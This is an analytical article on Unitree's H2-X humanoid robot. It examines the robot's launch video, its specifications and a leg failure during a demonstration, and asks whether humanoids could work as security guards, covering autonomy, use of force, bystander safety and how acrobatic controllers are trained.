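# Humanoid robots as security guards: the debate over Unitree's H2-X

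## What Unitree showed and what guards do

The H2-X "Kung Fu Legend Guardian" is a humanoid robot, meaning that it has a head, a trunk, two arms and two legs, and must balance to stay upright. The Chinese company Unitree Robotics presented it on 21 October 2026 in a one-minute video. In it, the robot kicks dents into cars, faces a man with a knife and lifts the front of a car off a trapped figure. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026), published in China the next day, described a heated online discussion, partly about humanoids working as security guards.

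Whether humanoid robots could work as security guards depends on the machine and the job. A good part of Unitree's video shows fighting, but much of a guard's work involves none.

### Unitree and the H2

Unitree, founded in 2016 and based in Hangzhou, makes two-legged and four-legged robots. In a 2026 leaflet, it calls itself a civilian robot company and mentions its appearances at China's televised Spring Festival Gala, the opening of the 2022 Winter Olympics and the show before the 2023 Super Bowl. According to 第一财经's *宇树科技股价坐上“过山车”* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, Unitree had 516 employees at the end of 2025 and had made a total of 18,000 two-legged humanoids by July 2026. The same article cites the market research firm Counterpoint, which found that entertainment, commercial shows, research, teaching and data collection accounted for more than 60% of global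 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%.

The H2-X is an offshoot of the H2, a full-sized humanoid that Unitree launched in October 2025. Unitree's product page lists the H2 as 182 cm tall and about 70 kg with its battery. The robot has 31 joints, with six in each leg, seven in each arm, three at the waist and two in the head. Its leg joints have a maximum torque of 360 newton-metres and its arm joints 120. Torque is turning force, so the force at the foot depends on the length of the leg. The H2's thigh and calf together measure 1.045 metres, so 360 newton-metres at the hip would give a steady push of about 345 newtons at the end of a straight leg, roughly the force needed to hold up 35 kg. A kick can hit much harder because the leg is moving fast when it lands and the target has to stop it.

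These figures are all for the H2. 凤凰网科技's *宇树发布H2-X“功夫传奇”机器人，这次主打“守护”* (2026), a launch-day report on a Chinese technology site, warned that the H2-X's configuration could not be confirmed until its formal specifications came out. Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) made the same point about its motors, joints, sensors and control systems. It is reasonable to guess from the H2 that the H2-X weighs 70 kg, but a robot that runs longer may well carry a heavier battery.

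### The launch video

The video lasts 61 seconds and opens with a note that Unitree filmed everything live and sped nothing up. The robot first vaults over a saloon car, then kicks in a car door and drives an elbow into a bonnet, according to *유니트리 H2-X 공개…'경호·차량 들어올리기' 시연, 최대 8시간 작동* (김, 2026), an article in a South Korean electronics newspaper. In a scrapyard at night, the robot then jumps off a red container, recovers its balance and turns from side to side, punching and kicking.

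Chinese reports put the height of that jump at 4 metres. *秀我中国｜会功夫的机器人来了 续航8小时* (刘 and 朱, 2026), a short item from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a forward roll on landing. Anything that falls 4 metres hits the ground at almost 9 metres per second, about 32 km/h, and a roll spreads the impact over a longer time and more of the body. The robot may also have landed on mats, which would soften the impact further, according to a social-media post republished in The Gilmer Mirror's *Unitree unveils H2-X robot* (2026). The post is thin evidence, but if there were mats, the jump would not prove that the robot could survive the same fall on concrete.

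In the scenes that follow, according to Free Press Journal, the robot fights off an intruder with a stick and disarms a man with a knife. Other accounts of the knife scene are milder. In *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, Landymore (2026) says the robot scares the man off. Wiedza o Chinach's *Unitree H2-X* (2026), a scene-by-scene account on a Polish news site about China, says only that it stands facing an armed attacker. A guard who takes a man's knife, unlike one who frightens him away without touching him, has used force, meaning physical action against a person to stop or compel them.

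In one rescue scene, the robot raises the front of a car so that someone can pull a dummy from underneath. Free Press Journal pointed out that this is less than lifting a whole car, but it is still a lot for a robot of this size. Unitree rates the H2's arm at about 7 kg of payload, with a peak of about 15 kg, while lifting one end of an ordinary car takes a force equal to the weight of several hundred kilograms. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a lifter who keeps the arms straight lifts with the legs. A car is also far lighter at the front without its engine, and neither Free Press Journal nor Wiedza o Chinach gives this car's weight. In another scene, the robot dives at a child dummy in the path of a slowly moving car and knocks it clear, sending it flying onto the pavement.

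Unitree's description of the H2-X is gentler than its pictures. According to Free Press Journal, the company's post on X presented the robot as a machine to "serve and guard" and asked people to use it "safely and in a friendly manner". Unitree launched the earlier H2 with a similar slogan, "born to serve everyone safely and friendly," quoted in eWeek's *Unitree H2*. Wiedza o Chinach reports that the company also advises people to stay two to three metres away from the H2-X while it is working. On the H2's product page, Unitree likewise asks users to keep "a sufficient safe distance" and to make no dangerous modifications. This advice is easy to follow during a stage act, but a robot bodyguard that steps between a woman and a person with a knife, as in Unitree's promotional scene, is well within three metres of both, contrary to the company's own safety advice.

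### Eight hours of standing

The one new number that Unitree published for the H2-X is its endurance, about eight hours while standing. 中财网's *宇树科技发布人形机器人“H2-X”，站立续航约8小时* (2026), a notice on a Chinese financial site, took the figure and the standing condition from the company's official video account. Free Press Journal found the same qualification in an on-screen caption, and Landymore also reported eight hours "while standing". Global Times called the figure a "maximum operating time" and compared it with three hours for the H2, which reads as though the robot could work a full shift.

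A humanoid uses power even when it stands still, because its motors hold the joints in place and its computers and sensors keep running. Walking, jumping and hitting use far more. RFID世界网's *宇树发布H2-X 功夫传奇* (2026), an unsigned article on a trade site, says that makers mostly measure their advertised maximum endurance at low load and at rest, and that endurance drops clearly once a robot jumps, fights or carries things. The source is weak, but physics supports its claim that endurance drops with activity.

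The H2's battery stores 0.972 kilowatt-hours, which allows an average draw of about 320 watts over three hours, or about 120 watts over eight. If the H2-X carries the same battery, the claimed eight hours must describe a robot that does very little, or one with much more efficient electronics and motors. If it does draw 320 watts, it needs a battery of about 2.6 kilowatt-hours, nearly three times as large. Unitree has not said which explanation is correct. It also doesn't state on the H2's page what the older robot was doing during its three hours, so the comparison in Global Times may be between a standing robot and a walking one.

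Eight hours in one place would be useful for a guard who watches a lobby, but the figure doesn't show how long the robot could chase and restrain people.

### What Unitree left out

Unitree did not give a price, sale date or full specification for the H2-X, or explain how the movements in the film were controlled. The standard H2 costs 199,000 yuan, according to *“功夫传奇”，最长续航8小时！宇树科技，上新* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News article on the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网. Free Press Journal found it listed at $29,900. TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* expressed doubt that the new model would go on general sale.

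Few details came out in the following days. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), published on 25 October after an H2-X had failed a side flip in Hangzhou, added that the company intends the robot for security and emergency rescue, and cited users who noted that it was not yet mass-produced. On 26 October 中国证券报's *宇树科技，一度涨超9%，攀至A股第五高价股* (2026) called the H2-X a new derivative of the H2 series and gave no further specifications. Free Press Journal, updated the same day, still listed price and sales plans as unknown. Unitree does not seem to have published any of these missing details by early December 2026, though the press could have missed an unannounced change to a product page.

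### Who was steering

The missing account of the controls matters most, because the same kick can come about in three quite different ways.

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. In the knife scene, an autonomous H2-X would have had to notice the man, recognise the knife, work out whom he was threatening and decide to step in. If the robot was teleoperated, a person steering it live from a distance did all the noticing and deciding. A robot running a pre-programmed motion replays a movement that someone prepared in advance, so it would have stepped forward and raised its arms on cue even if the man had not been there.

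A humanoid replaying a prepared flip still has to correct its balance many times a second to avoid falling over. In August, Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reported that an industry insider credited another Unitree robot's steady landing from a two-metre jump to algorithms that adjust its balance. These automatic corrections can look like alertness, but they play no part in deciding whom to kick.

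An edited video cannot distinguish these cases because it shows the movement but not where the command came from. 김 made this point about the launch video and concluded that viewers should judge the robot's athletic performance separately from its ability to work autonomously in real surroundings. 凤凰网科技 was just as cautious about the rescue scenes. The note at the start of the video rules out sped-up footage, but not an off-camera operator, a prepared routine or repeated attempts at each scene.

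Unitree's equipment could have been used to make the video in any of the three ways, or in a mixture of them. The H2 comes with a manual controller, a pair of cameras and an onboard computer. For a sister model, the H2 Plus, Unitree lists a teleoperation tool that records human demonstrations as training data, and software for training and testing control programs in simulation before they run on the robot.

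A prepared routine would have been enough to produce the video, though. The film crew chose where the cars stood, when the dummy would be in the road and how the actor with the knife would move, so the robot did not need to work anything out for itself. This does not prove that Unitree used a prepared routine, but it means the video is not evidence of autonomy. Test footage could be evidence if a stranger to the crew walked up at a moment of their own choosing, sometimes with a knife and sometimes with an umbrella, and one unbroken shot showed both the robot and everyone holding a controller. Viewers would then learn something about what the robot can tell apart.

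Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, speaks as if that problem is still unsolved. He predicts a "ChatGPT moment" for robots. According to 东方财富网, he defines this as the point at which a robot in an unfamiliar place can complete about 80% of everyday tasks from spoken or written instructions alone. At the World Robot Conference earlier in 2026, he said it was ideally two to three years away, but perhaps five to ten. The day after the H2-X launch, he said it could come as early as next year. The evening before the launch, Unitree warned investors in a notice about its share price that the humanoid industry was at an early commercial stage and that the maturity of the technology was uncertain.

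### Three kinds of guard work

The least dramatic part of a guard's job is to observe and report, which means watching, recording and calling for help without touching anyone. A guard on this duty walks a round, tries the doors, looks at camera screens, writes down what happened and calls the police. To do the same, a machine needs sensors, a way to move around and a reliable connection. It does not need arms, or legs if the floor is flat. The ability to stand for eight hours is useful for this work.

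Guards also deter people by being visible. A uniformed guard at the entrance discourages theft and fights because people expect to be noticed, identified or stopped. A robot with a camera can plausibly notice and identify people, but the expectation of being stopped lasts only as long as people believe the robot will act. The launch video might strengthen that belief. Someone who has watched an H2-X kick in a car door may keep away from one that can only stand there, though the effect would probably weaken once regular visitors learned that it couldn't intervene.

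Physical intervention, which means blocking, holding or striking a person, is the rare and dangerous part of a guard's work. Most of what the H2-X does in the attack scenes is physical intervention, if Free Press Journal is right that it disarms the man with the knife. If Landymore's description is more accurate, the knife scene shows deterrence. The scenes with the lifted car and the child dummy show rescue. Many guards may have to attempt a rescue, which isn't directed against anybody but can still injure the person being saved.

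The three require very different machines. If a robot that only observes mistakes a cleaner for a burglar, the result is an unnecessary telephone call. If a robot that intervenes makes the same mistake, it knocks the cleaner down. Evidence that a robot patrols well is therefore poor evidence that it should use force on people, and its ability to kick is no evidence that it can patrol.

### Necessity and proportionality

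Whether force against a person was justified usually depends on whether it was necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if nothing milder would have worked, such as a warning, a step back, a locked door or waiting for the police. It is proportionate if the harm done was not excessive for the threat.

Force can pass one test and fail the other. If the only way to stop a thief running off with a bar of chocolate is to break his leg, doing so is necessary but wildly disproportionate. If a man with a knife is coming towards a glass door that a guard could lock by pressing a button, and the guard goes out and knocks him down instead, the blow may be proportionate to the knife, but it is unnecessary. Whether force passes the tests can also change from second to second. Once an attacker has dropped his knife and put up his hands, a blow that would have been lawful a moment earlier is an assault.

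A guard makes these judgements on the spot, from a person's tone of voice, the distance to the nearest exit, or whether a man looks drunk and lost rather than violent. With a teleoperated robot, a person would still make them, but through a camera and over a radio link, with less to see and some delay. An autonomous robot would need software that can tell a knife from a telephone and a threat from a joke, and that can choose a light push when that is enough. With a pre-programmed motion, whoever presses the start button makes the judgement before the encounter, and nobody makes a new one if the scene changes.

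## What people said about robot guards after the launch

At first, people discussing the H2-X online talked mostly about the robot lifting a car. On 22 October, the day after the launch, the topic "Unitree robot demonstrated lifting a car to rescue people" trended on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported on the topic that afternoon, but its headline was about humanoids serving as security guards.

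### The comments and where they come from

Global Times printed six comments. One, attributed only to "some netizens", hoped that a single humanoid would someday be enough to guard a house. A Weibo user named Wangxiumeihui called the rescue scene "very practical". Lu Xixin, also on Weibo, called robot guards "a natural development trend" and wrote that the key was the control technology, "to do good, not harm". Another user remembered that the robot could hardly stand three years ago. On X, Ray Wang listed security, emergency response and patrols as uses for the robot. Darius Dawid, the only sceptic of the six, called the endurance figure impressive but said that the future of humanoids also depended on autonomy, safety and reliability, and asked to see what the robot could do in the real world.

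The six comments are thin evidence of public opinion. Global Times picked them from a trending discussion, and the article gives no count or survey to support its claim that most Weibo users were amazed. A topic can trend because people admire it or because they are making fun of it. As a state-run newspaper, Global Times also has a reason to prefer praise for a Chinese company, though three days later it printed complaints from Weibo about the robot's broken leg. The comments show which arguments people were making within a day of the launch, but not how many Chinese people would want a robot guard.

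The newspaper's Chinese-language edition, 环球时报, covered reactions abroad on 23 October in *中国最新款机器人，把外国人看呆了！* (2026). The article names three people who were impressed by the robot lifting a car. The American technology vlogger JerryRigEverything wrote that lifting cars was a lot better than selling popcorn, a dig at a Tesla robot that had served it at a restaurant. Mohammed Qasem, a Kuwaiti academic who popularises science, called Unitree crazy. The third was Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The article also reports that a number of French users thought their country's shopkeepers could use such a guard during riots.

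The car lift impressed people most, but Unitree captioned the scene as filmed with props and "for reference only", according to the same article. The company has not disclosed whether the robot lifted the car by itself or had help.

The comments on Reddit were harsher, at least as a Chinese columnist retold them. The columnist, who signs as 斯马克机器人版 (2026), published *富人从来不缺给自己洗碗的人* ("The rich never lack people to wash their dishes") on the technology site TMTPost on 27 October. In the columnist's paraphrase, one commenter said the rich wanted robots that could beat people up, and would fill warehouses with them in case anyone came to share out their property. Another hoped for an off switch that was easy to reach. The column gives no usernames or links, so these comments are even harder to check than the ones in Global Times.

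Neither Global Times article quotes a lawyer, a security company or a working guard, so readers can judge the arguments only on their merits. The arguments concern whether a humanoid could do the job, whether it would injure the people around it, and who would be responsible for its use of force.

### Feasibility

Optimists say that three years ago these robots could hardly stand and now one of them turns somersaults, so a robot that can guard a house should not be far away. The progress is real, but their conclusion holds only if robots get better at guarding as fast as they got better at somersaults. The TMTPost columnist gives a good reason to doubt this. A company that spends money on bigger motors, a stiffer frame and more torque may have a stronger robot almost at once, but spending does not improve a robot's skill in the same way.

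Viewers may also assume that a humanoid has skills they haven't seen it use. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* quotes the roboticist Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, who says that people see a humanoid dance and assume it can do whatever a dancing person can do. He was talking about such videos in general, and he has an interest in criticising competitors, but his point also applies to the knife scene. A person who can face down an attacker can almost certainly also tell a knife from a telephone, open a door and explain to the police what happened, but a robot may have learned only the fighting stance.

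*Китайский Терминатор получил новую работу* (2026), an article on the Russian information-security site SecurityLab, points out that Unitree has presented no independent tests of the robot's ability to protect or rescue anyone. Anyone who wants to put the robot among strangers needs evidence beyond the launch video, which is an advertisement and may not show everything the robot can do.

Landymore asked, "Will the robot know when to intervene without being told to?" This is hard because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that 1,000 people cross a lobby every day, and that the robot mistakes a harmless person for an attacker only once in 10,000 crossings. It would make about 36 such mistakes a year. If it also recognised one real attack that year, about 36 of its 37 interventions would be against the wrong person. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises wherever harmless visitors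 vastly outnumber attackers.

A defender of robot guards could answer that human guards also misjudge people, so they start by walking over, asking a question and watching the reaction. If a robot did the same, most of its 36 mistakes would only embarrass someone briefly. I think this is the best reply available, but it works only when there is time to ask. In the knife scene, as SecurityLab describes it, the robot steps in front of the attacker instantly. The faster a robot has to act, the less it can check, and the situations that seem to call for a bodyguard often require quick action.

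Even the breakthrough that Wang Xingxing forecasts might not be enough for guard work. A robot that met his 80% test would be impressive in a home, where somebody else can do the rest of the tasks. But people hire guards to handle unusual events, which are what the robot would be most likely to get wrong.

The hope that one humanoid could watch a house is easier to defend if the robot only observes and reports, because it then doesn't need to judge when to use force. Unlike a fixed camera, it can also go and look behind the shed. But a few cameras or a small wheeled robot could do most of this. The case for a humanoid depends on what its arms and legs add, such as opening doors and climbing stairs, and the launch video shows neither.

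One user replied to the video with footage of a traffic accident in which passers-by had to find many helpers to lift a car off someone. The user argued that a robot that could do this alone would be a great help to rescuers. That is true if the robot is already at the scene and can lift an ordinary car. A hydraulic jack can also do the lifting and costs far less, but it takes time to position and needs firm ground. A humanoid would have to be quicker than the jack and no more likely to drop the car.

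### Bystander safety

Landymore's most concrete objection is to the scene with the child dummy. He wrote that a real child who landed on the pavement like that would probably end up with brain damage. So a robot could save a child from the car and still injure them badly.

A rough calculation supports the worry. If a 70 kg robot jogging gently at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 20 kg child and the two move on together, their speed is 70 × 3 ÷ 90, or about 2.3 metres per second. A child who bounces off moves faster. The landing may be worse than the push, because a head that falls one metre hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second, or 16 km/h.

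The push would be easy to defend if the car were fast, because a concussion is better than being run over and a parent would have pushed the child too. But Landymore notes that the car in the video is moving slowly. At walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second, it would have pushed the child more gently than the robot in this example, though its wheels could still have killed the child. A slow car may also leave time to shout, wave at the driver or pull the child back by the arm. A good rescuer chooses the mildest action that will work, and the principle of necessity requires a guard to do the same.

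In SecurityLab's account, the H2-X pushes the dummy away and ends up under the car itself. The robot's one advantage here is that its owner can replace it, whereas a human rescuer might die. That is a good reason to send machines into danger, but a child pushed out of the way would land just as hard.

SecurityLab also calls it a paradox that Unitree advises people to keep their distance from a robot meant to protect them. But the same notice tells viewers not to copy the stunts, so Unitree may have been thinking of hobbyists using today's robots rather than people using a finished guard. A finished guard would need different advice and some evidence that following it was safe.

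The Reddit commenter's off switch could make a robot that has to balance fall over. According to *灵犀X2 旗舰版用户使用指南*, the manual for a humanoid made by the Chinese company AgiBot, pressing the emergency stop on the remote control makes all the joints go slack, and the robot collapses. AgiBot tells users to keep the robot in a protective frame and to press the button only in an emergency. If the H2-X stopped the same way, pressing the button while it was leaning over somebody could drop 70 kg on them.

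The makers of a guard robot must also decide who can press its stop button. If anyone can, an attacker will press it first, but if only the owner can, a bystander whom the robot has mistaken for an attacker cannot stop it. Giving the button to a remote supervisor might be a reasonable compromise, as long as the supervisor is watching and the connection holds.

### Use of force

Lu Xixin's remark about control expresses the most hopeful view of force in the discussion, that strength is neither good nor bad and a robot that people control well will use it for good. But "control" can mean either that the robot follows its owner's orders or that it uses only justified force. These meanings conflict when an owner orders the robot to hit a trespasser who is already walking away, because a robot limited to justified force would have to refuse.

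Landymore asked whether customers should expect kung fu whenever they felt threatened. A person can feel threatened by a stranger who is only asking for directions. If the owner's fear is enough to set off the robot, nobody has checked whether force is necessary.

The TMTPost columnist, who makes the most developed argument about force, writes that rich people have until now mainly been able to buy passive protection, such as walls, alarms and armoured cars, which slows an attacker down until help arrives. They could also hire bodyguards, who may shoot, but bodyguards can lose their licences, must obey legal limits, can be held liable and have a professional conscience that their employer cannot overrule. A machine that an owner can simply buy, and that can use force on people, has none of these constraints. The columnist concludes that robot guards would put the power to strike back into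 private hands, after centuries in which states had disbanded private armies and banned duels. The argument draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

Private owners have long kept guard dogs, which can maul an intruder without waiting for an order, and in some countries they can buy guns. The column's claim that humanoids would be the first household device designed to use force on people is therefore true, if at all, only because dogs don't count as devices. If a robot injured someone, a court could still hold the owner, the operator or the manufacturer responsible, just as it could hold a dog's owner responsible.

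The argument about conscience is harder to answer. A human guard can refuse an order to hit someone, whereas liability applies only after the person has been hit. Employers know a guard might refuse, which probably stops some of them from giving the order. A robot's software could prevent it from hitting someone who is retreating, but this would depend on the manufacturer's skill and on whether the owner can switch the software off.

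### Guards who cannot desert

The columnist expects rich buyers to want robots that can fight. They have little need for a robot that does housework, because they already have dishwashers, nannies, drivers and cooks. Their problem is that human staff can resign, steal, accept a better offer or change sides at the worst possible moment. A robot guard cannot desert, but it has to be able to fight to be useful. Because early buyers shape a new product, the columnist argues, humanoids would then develop towards fighting rather than useful work.

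As evidence, the column cites a story by the American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff (2022) describes being driven into the desert to give a talk and finding an audience of five wealthy men from technology investing and hedge funds. One of them, the head of a brokerage, had nearly finished an underground bunker and asked how he could keep authority over his guards after "the event", their word for a general collapse. The men considered locking the food supply with combinations only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and "maybe" using robots, if the technology came "in time". Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards as friends now, and they rolled their eyes.

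The column retells most of this accurately, but it gets the date wrong. Its heading puts the meeting in 2022, the year of that article. Rushkoff's earlier essay, *Survival of the Richest*, places it "last year", and its mention of the end of the second season of the television series *Westworld* suggests that he wrote it in about 2018. The column also says that "these CEOs" have now finished their bunkers, whereas Rushkoff mentions one man whose bunker was nearly complete. It is rightly careful about the men's wealth, saying that at least two of the five are billionaires. In Next Big Idea Club's *How the Mega-Rich Plan to Outsmart Doomsday*, Rushkoff says that he later confirmed two and doesn't know about the others.

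Even when told correctly, the story is one man's account of a conversation with five people he does not name. It shows that some rich men were considering robot guards years before the H2-X, out of concern that human guards might turn on them. It doesn't show that such people are buying humanoids. The market figures Yicai cited suggest otherwise, since most humanoids go to entertainment, research and similar uses. The column says such a guard is worth most when nobody knows about it, so the columnist might answer that rich buyers would keep their robots secret. Sales figures could then never count against the theory, which makes it hard to test.

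The column's second piece of evidence comes from Hardened Structures, an American builder of fortified homes. Its founder, Brian Camden, reportedly told the Washington Post that he includes "anti-mutiny" procedures in his designs to stop guards or other residents from seizing control. This is better evidence that the fear is real, because customers are apparently paying to address it, but it concerns buildings and procedures rather than robots.

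A robot guard would also be less dependable than people making this argument assume. It needs electricity, spare parts, passwords and someone who can repair it, and whoever controls any of these has leverage over the owner. A technician who maintains twenty robot guards could change sides just as a head of security could, and would take all twenty along. According to the column, Camden's customers are preparing above all for a long power grid failure. The robot can stand for eight hours on a full battery, so during a long failure it would depend on whoever controlled the generator.

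## The fall at the Hangzhou demonstration

On 22 October 2026, the day after the launch, Unitree demonstrated the H2-X live at the World Physical AI Conference in Hangzhou, which was also a summit for the company's partners. The robot performed a kung fu routine and attempted a side flip. It landed off balance and fell, and one of its lower legs came off, according to 观察者网's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that describes footage from the event. TechWeb's *宇树H2-X人形机器人侧空翻表演时腿部脱落，官方暂未回应* (2026) adds that the right leg separated at the joint and that some reports mentioned what looked like sparks from the knee.

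Unitree did not explain the accident in the following days. Global Times contacted the company on Sunday 25 October and got no reply.

### Reactions on Weibo and on the stock market

Weibo users disagreed about how much the fall mattered. Global Times cited some who thought Unitree should keep such errors to a minimum even in a robot it does not yet mass-produce, and others who saw them as a natural part of technical progress. A user called Nana wrote that the accident was no reason to reject robotics, but that the motion algorithms and mechanical design had room for improvement. Another, Qiuyezhiyin, wanted a more rigid structure. A third argued that engineers should test extensively and design for material strength and redundancy as well as speed, where redundancy means spare strength or a second part that carries the load when the first one fails.

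Others made fun of it. *宇树机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿，前一天刚演示踢凹车门* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 鞭牛士, reports a joke that the guardian robot couldn't even guard itself. The joke worked because, according to the article, Unitree's publicity the day before had stressed that the robot could withstand falls and impacts.

Unitree's shares rose 20%, the exchange's daily limit, on 23 October, the day after the fall. They closed at 624 yuan, which valued the company at about 252 billion yuan. The rise is poor evidence that investors had considered the accident and dismissed it. 观察者网 and 鞭牛士 both published their reports on Saturday 24 October, after trading had ended for the week, so many buyers may not have seen the footage. Buyers had also just heard an optimistic forecast from Wang Xingxing. The share price was already volatile, having risen 460% on its first day of trading in August and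 fallen about 19% the next day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*).

### Why the leg may have come off

TechWeb collected several possible causes from media reports and unnamed analysts. One is that the ground pushes back with several thousand newtons when the robot lands, so a delay of a few milliseconds in the sensor readings could overload and snap a load-bearing pin in the leg. Another is that the legs probably contain light materials such as carbon fibre, which would leave little spare strength.

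The estimate of the force is plausible. If the H2-X weighs 70 kg, like the H2, and its body drops half a metre from the top of the flip, it reaches the ground at about 3.1 metres per second. Stopping it within a tenth of a second takes an average force of about 2,900 newtons, including its weight. If one leg takes all of this force with the knee bent 20 cm out of line, the load on the knee is 580 newton-metres. The H2's leg joints can produce at most 360. Two legs landing together would have to resist only 290 each, so a slightly uneven landing could be enough to overload one knee. An overloaded motor would let the knee fold rather than break, but the pins and gears also have to carry the load.

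TechWeb also distinguishes between exerting force and absorbing it. A robot's motors largely determine how hard it kicks a car door, but the force of a landing depends on how fast the robot is falling and how well its legs cushion the impact. A high torque figure therefore doesn't show that a robot can survive a blow.

TechWeb and 观察者网 both report that the robot lost its balance before its leg came off. If so, toppling sideways onto a mat was enough to break the leg, perhaps after the landing had weakened it. That would be a more serious problem for a robot guard than if a pin had snapped under the force of the landing and caused the fall. A guard would not need to do flips, but it could easily be pushed over in a fight.

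### How much one fall proves

The fall provides almost no evidence about whether an H2-X could stand in a lobby and watch the door. A guard who only observes and reports doesn't need to jump, and a robot that can't land a flip may still stand safely for hours.

The fall is more relevant to physical intervention. An attacker will push, kick and pull at a robot that gets in the way, and the floor will probably be harder than a mat. A human guard who falls can usually get up again, but a humanoid that has lost a lower leg can't, which leaves the person it was protecting alone with the attacker.

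One accident is some evidence of how often the robot fails, but it can't establish the rate. A visitor who watched a single side flip would have been 30 times as likely to see a failure if the H2-X failed 30% of its attempts as if it failed 1%. Seeing a failure should therefore make the higher rate seem more likely than it did before, though less so if the robot had already landed dozens of flips that nobody posted. Unitree could settle the question of the failure rate by publishing the number of attempts and failures.

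The Weibo users who called failures natural have a point, because engineers learn a great deal from breaking prototypes. That justifies failures during development, but a customer who wants a bodyguard needs to know that they have become rare.

### The crashes in Beijing in August

Two months earlier, several humanoids had lost control in Beijing before the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which ran from 22 to 26 August. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, lists robots that crashed into barriers, broke at the waist or thrashed about. The entry is a short AI-generated summary and gives no count, so it doesn't show how common these failures were.

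One of the robots was a Unitree H1, an older full-sized model. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) describes it sprinting, veering off course and crashing. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. The two articles appeared a day apart and may well describe the same crash.

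Like the fall in Hangzhou, these accidents happened to robots working close to their limits. Guards don't need to run at record speed, but they sometimes have to chase people, so the H1's crash is more relevant to guarding than a failed flip. In August Unitree claimed a top speed of 12.66 metres per second for a new humanoid, according to Yicai. If its feet gripped a dry floor about as well as a person's shoes, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it would need about 16 metres to stop from that speed, compared with about one metre from a jogging pace of 3 metres per second. To chase a thief safely through a shopping centre at full speed, it would have to see a pushchair 16 metres ahead and run without veering.

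The thrashing is also a different kind of problem from a fall, because a falling robot hits whatever is beneath it once, while a thrashing one can keep hitting people all around it until someone cuts the power.

### How engineers train a kick

Engineers usually teach a humanoid an acrobatic move by training a motion-tracking controller, a program that makes the robot follow a recorded movement without falling over. Unitree probably does something similar, since its draft prospectus, *招股说明书（上会稿）* (2026), lists reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, among its core technologies.

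Engineers start with a recording of a person doing the kick, usually in a suit with markers or sensors. They adapt the recording to the robot's body, which has different proportions and fewer joints, to get the angle each joint should have at each moment.

Then they simulate thousands of copies of the robot, all practising at the same time. A neural network controls each copy. Perhaps 50 times a second, the network receives the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body and the next posture in the recording. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and the motors turn the joints towards those angles.

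After every step, the training program scores how closely the robot matched the recording. A common formula is

r = exp(−e² / σ²)

where r is the reward, e is the error in the joint angles and σ sets how strict the scoring is. With σ at 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, an error of 0.1 radians earns a reward of 0.89, while an error of 0.6 earns only 0.02. The program adds similar scores for the position and speed of the body, takes points off for jerky movement and ends the attempt if the robot falls. At first the network flails. The training program then makes small changes to it, so that actions which led to higher rewards become more likely, and after an enormous number of attempts the simulated robot can kick and land.

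A simulation is never quite accurate, so engineers vary it on purpose. They change the floor's friction, the robot's weight and the sensor delay from one attempt to the next, and they shove the robot at random. A network that handles all of this is more likely to work on a real floor. It may still fail if the real landing is harsher than anything in the simulation, and it won't learn to protect the robot's legs if they can't break in the simulation.

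A controller like this receives information only about the robot's own body and the recording, so it can perform a perfect kick without any information about who is standing in front of it. The formula rewards it for matching the recording, so a kick that hits a child gets the same reward as one that hits the air, as long as the robot keeps its balance.

Such a robot can still appear to aim. *China's Unitree six-foot humanoid robot shows off precise flying kicks* (Ngo, 2026) describes footage of an H2 smashing a hanging watermelon with a spinning kick and striking sandbags weighing 30 and 60 kg. The robot doesn't have to see the melon if somebody hangs it where the foot will pass. In the same footage, Wang Xingxing steps back, visibly startled by a flying kick, but nothing in the video shows that the robot could see him.

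An accident in 2025 made the problem more obvious. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, kicked an engineer during a test in China while copying a person's movements in real time rather than replaying a recorded routine. The robot reproduced the movement well enough, but the engineer was in the way.

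Engineers can add a camera and a program that detects people, and forbid the robot to kick when anyone is near. But a robot bodyguard couldn't do its job under that rule or while keeping the distance Unitree recommends.

### What stopping an attacker would take

A robot that intervened on its own would first have to recognise the attack. Small weapons are hard to see from a distance. At 5 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a width of 10 metres, so a knife 20 cm long and 3 cm wide takes up about 38 by 6 pixels. At 10 metres, it takes up about 19 by 3. A phone in a dark case can look similar, especially in a moving hand. A better lens would help, but many attackers don't show a knife until they are close, and some have no weapon at all.

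The robot would also have to tell the attacker from the victim. If two people are struggling and one has a knife, that person may be the victim, who has just taken it from the attacker. A guard who saw the last ten seconds would know, so the robot needs to remember what each person did and keep track of who is who while they grab and turn each other around. If it arrives too late to see what happened, it may have to ask who the attacker is.

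The robot would have very little time to recognise an attack and block it. An attacker running at 5 metres per second covers 3 metres in 0.6 seconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs a third of a second to take ten, which might be enough to distinguish a lunge from a wave. The robot would then have less than 0.3 seconds to choose a response and move its 70 kg body into the attacker's path.

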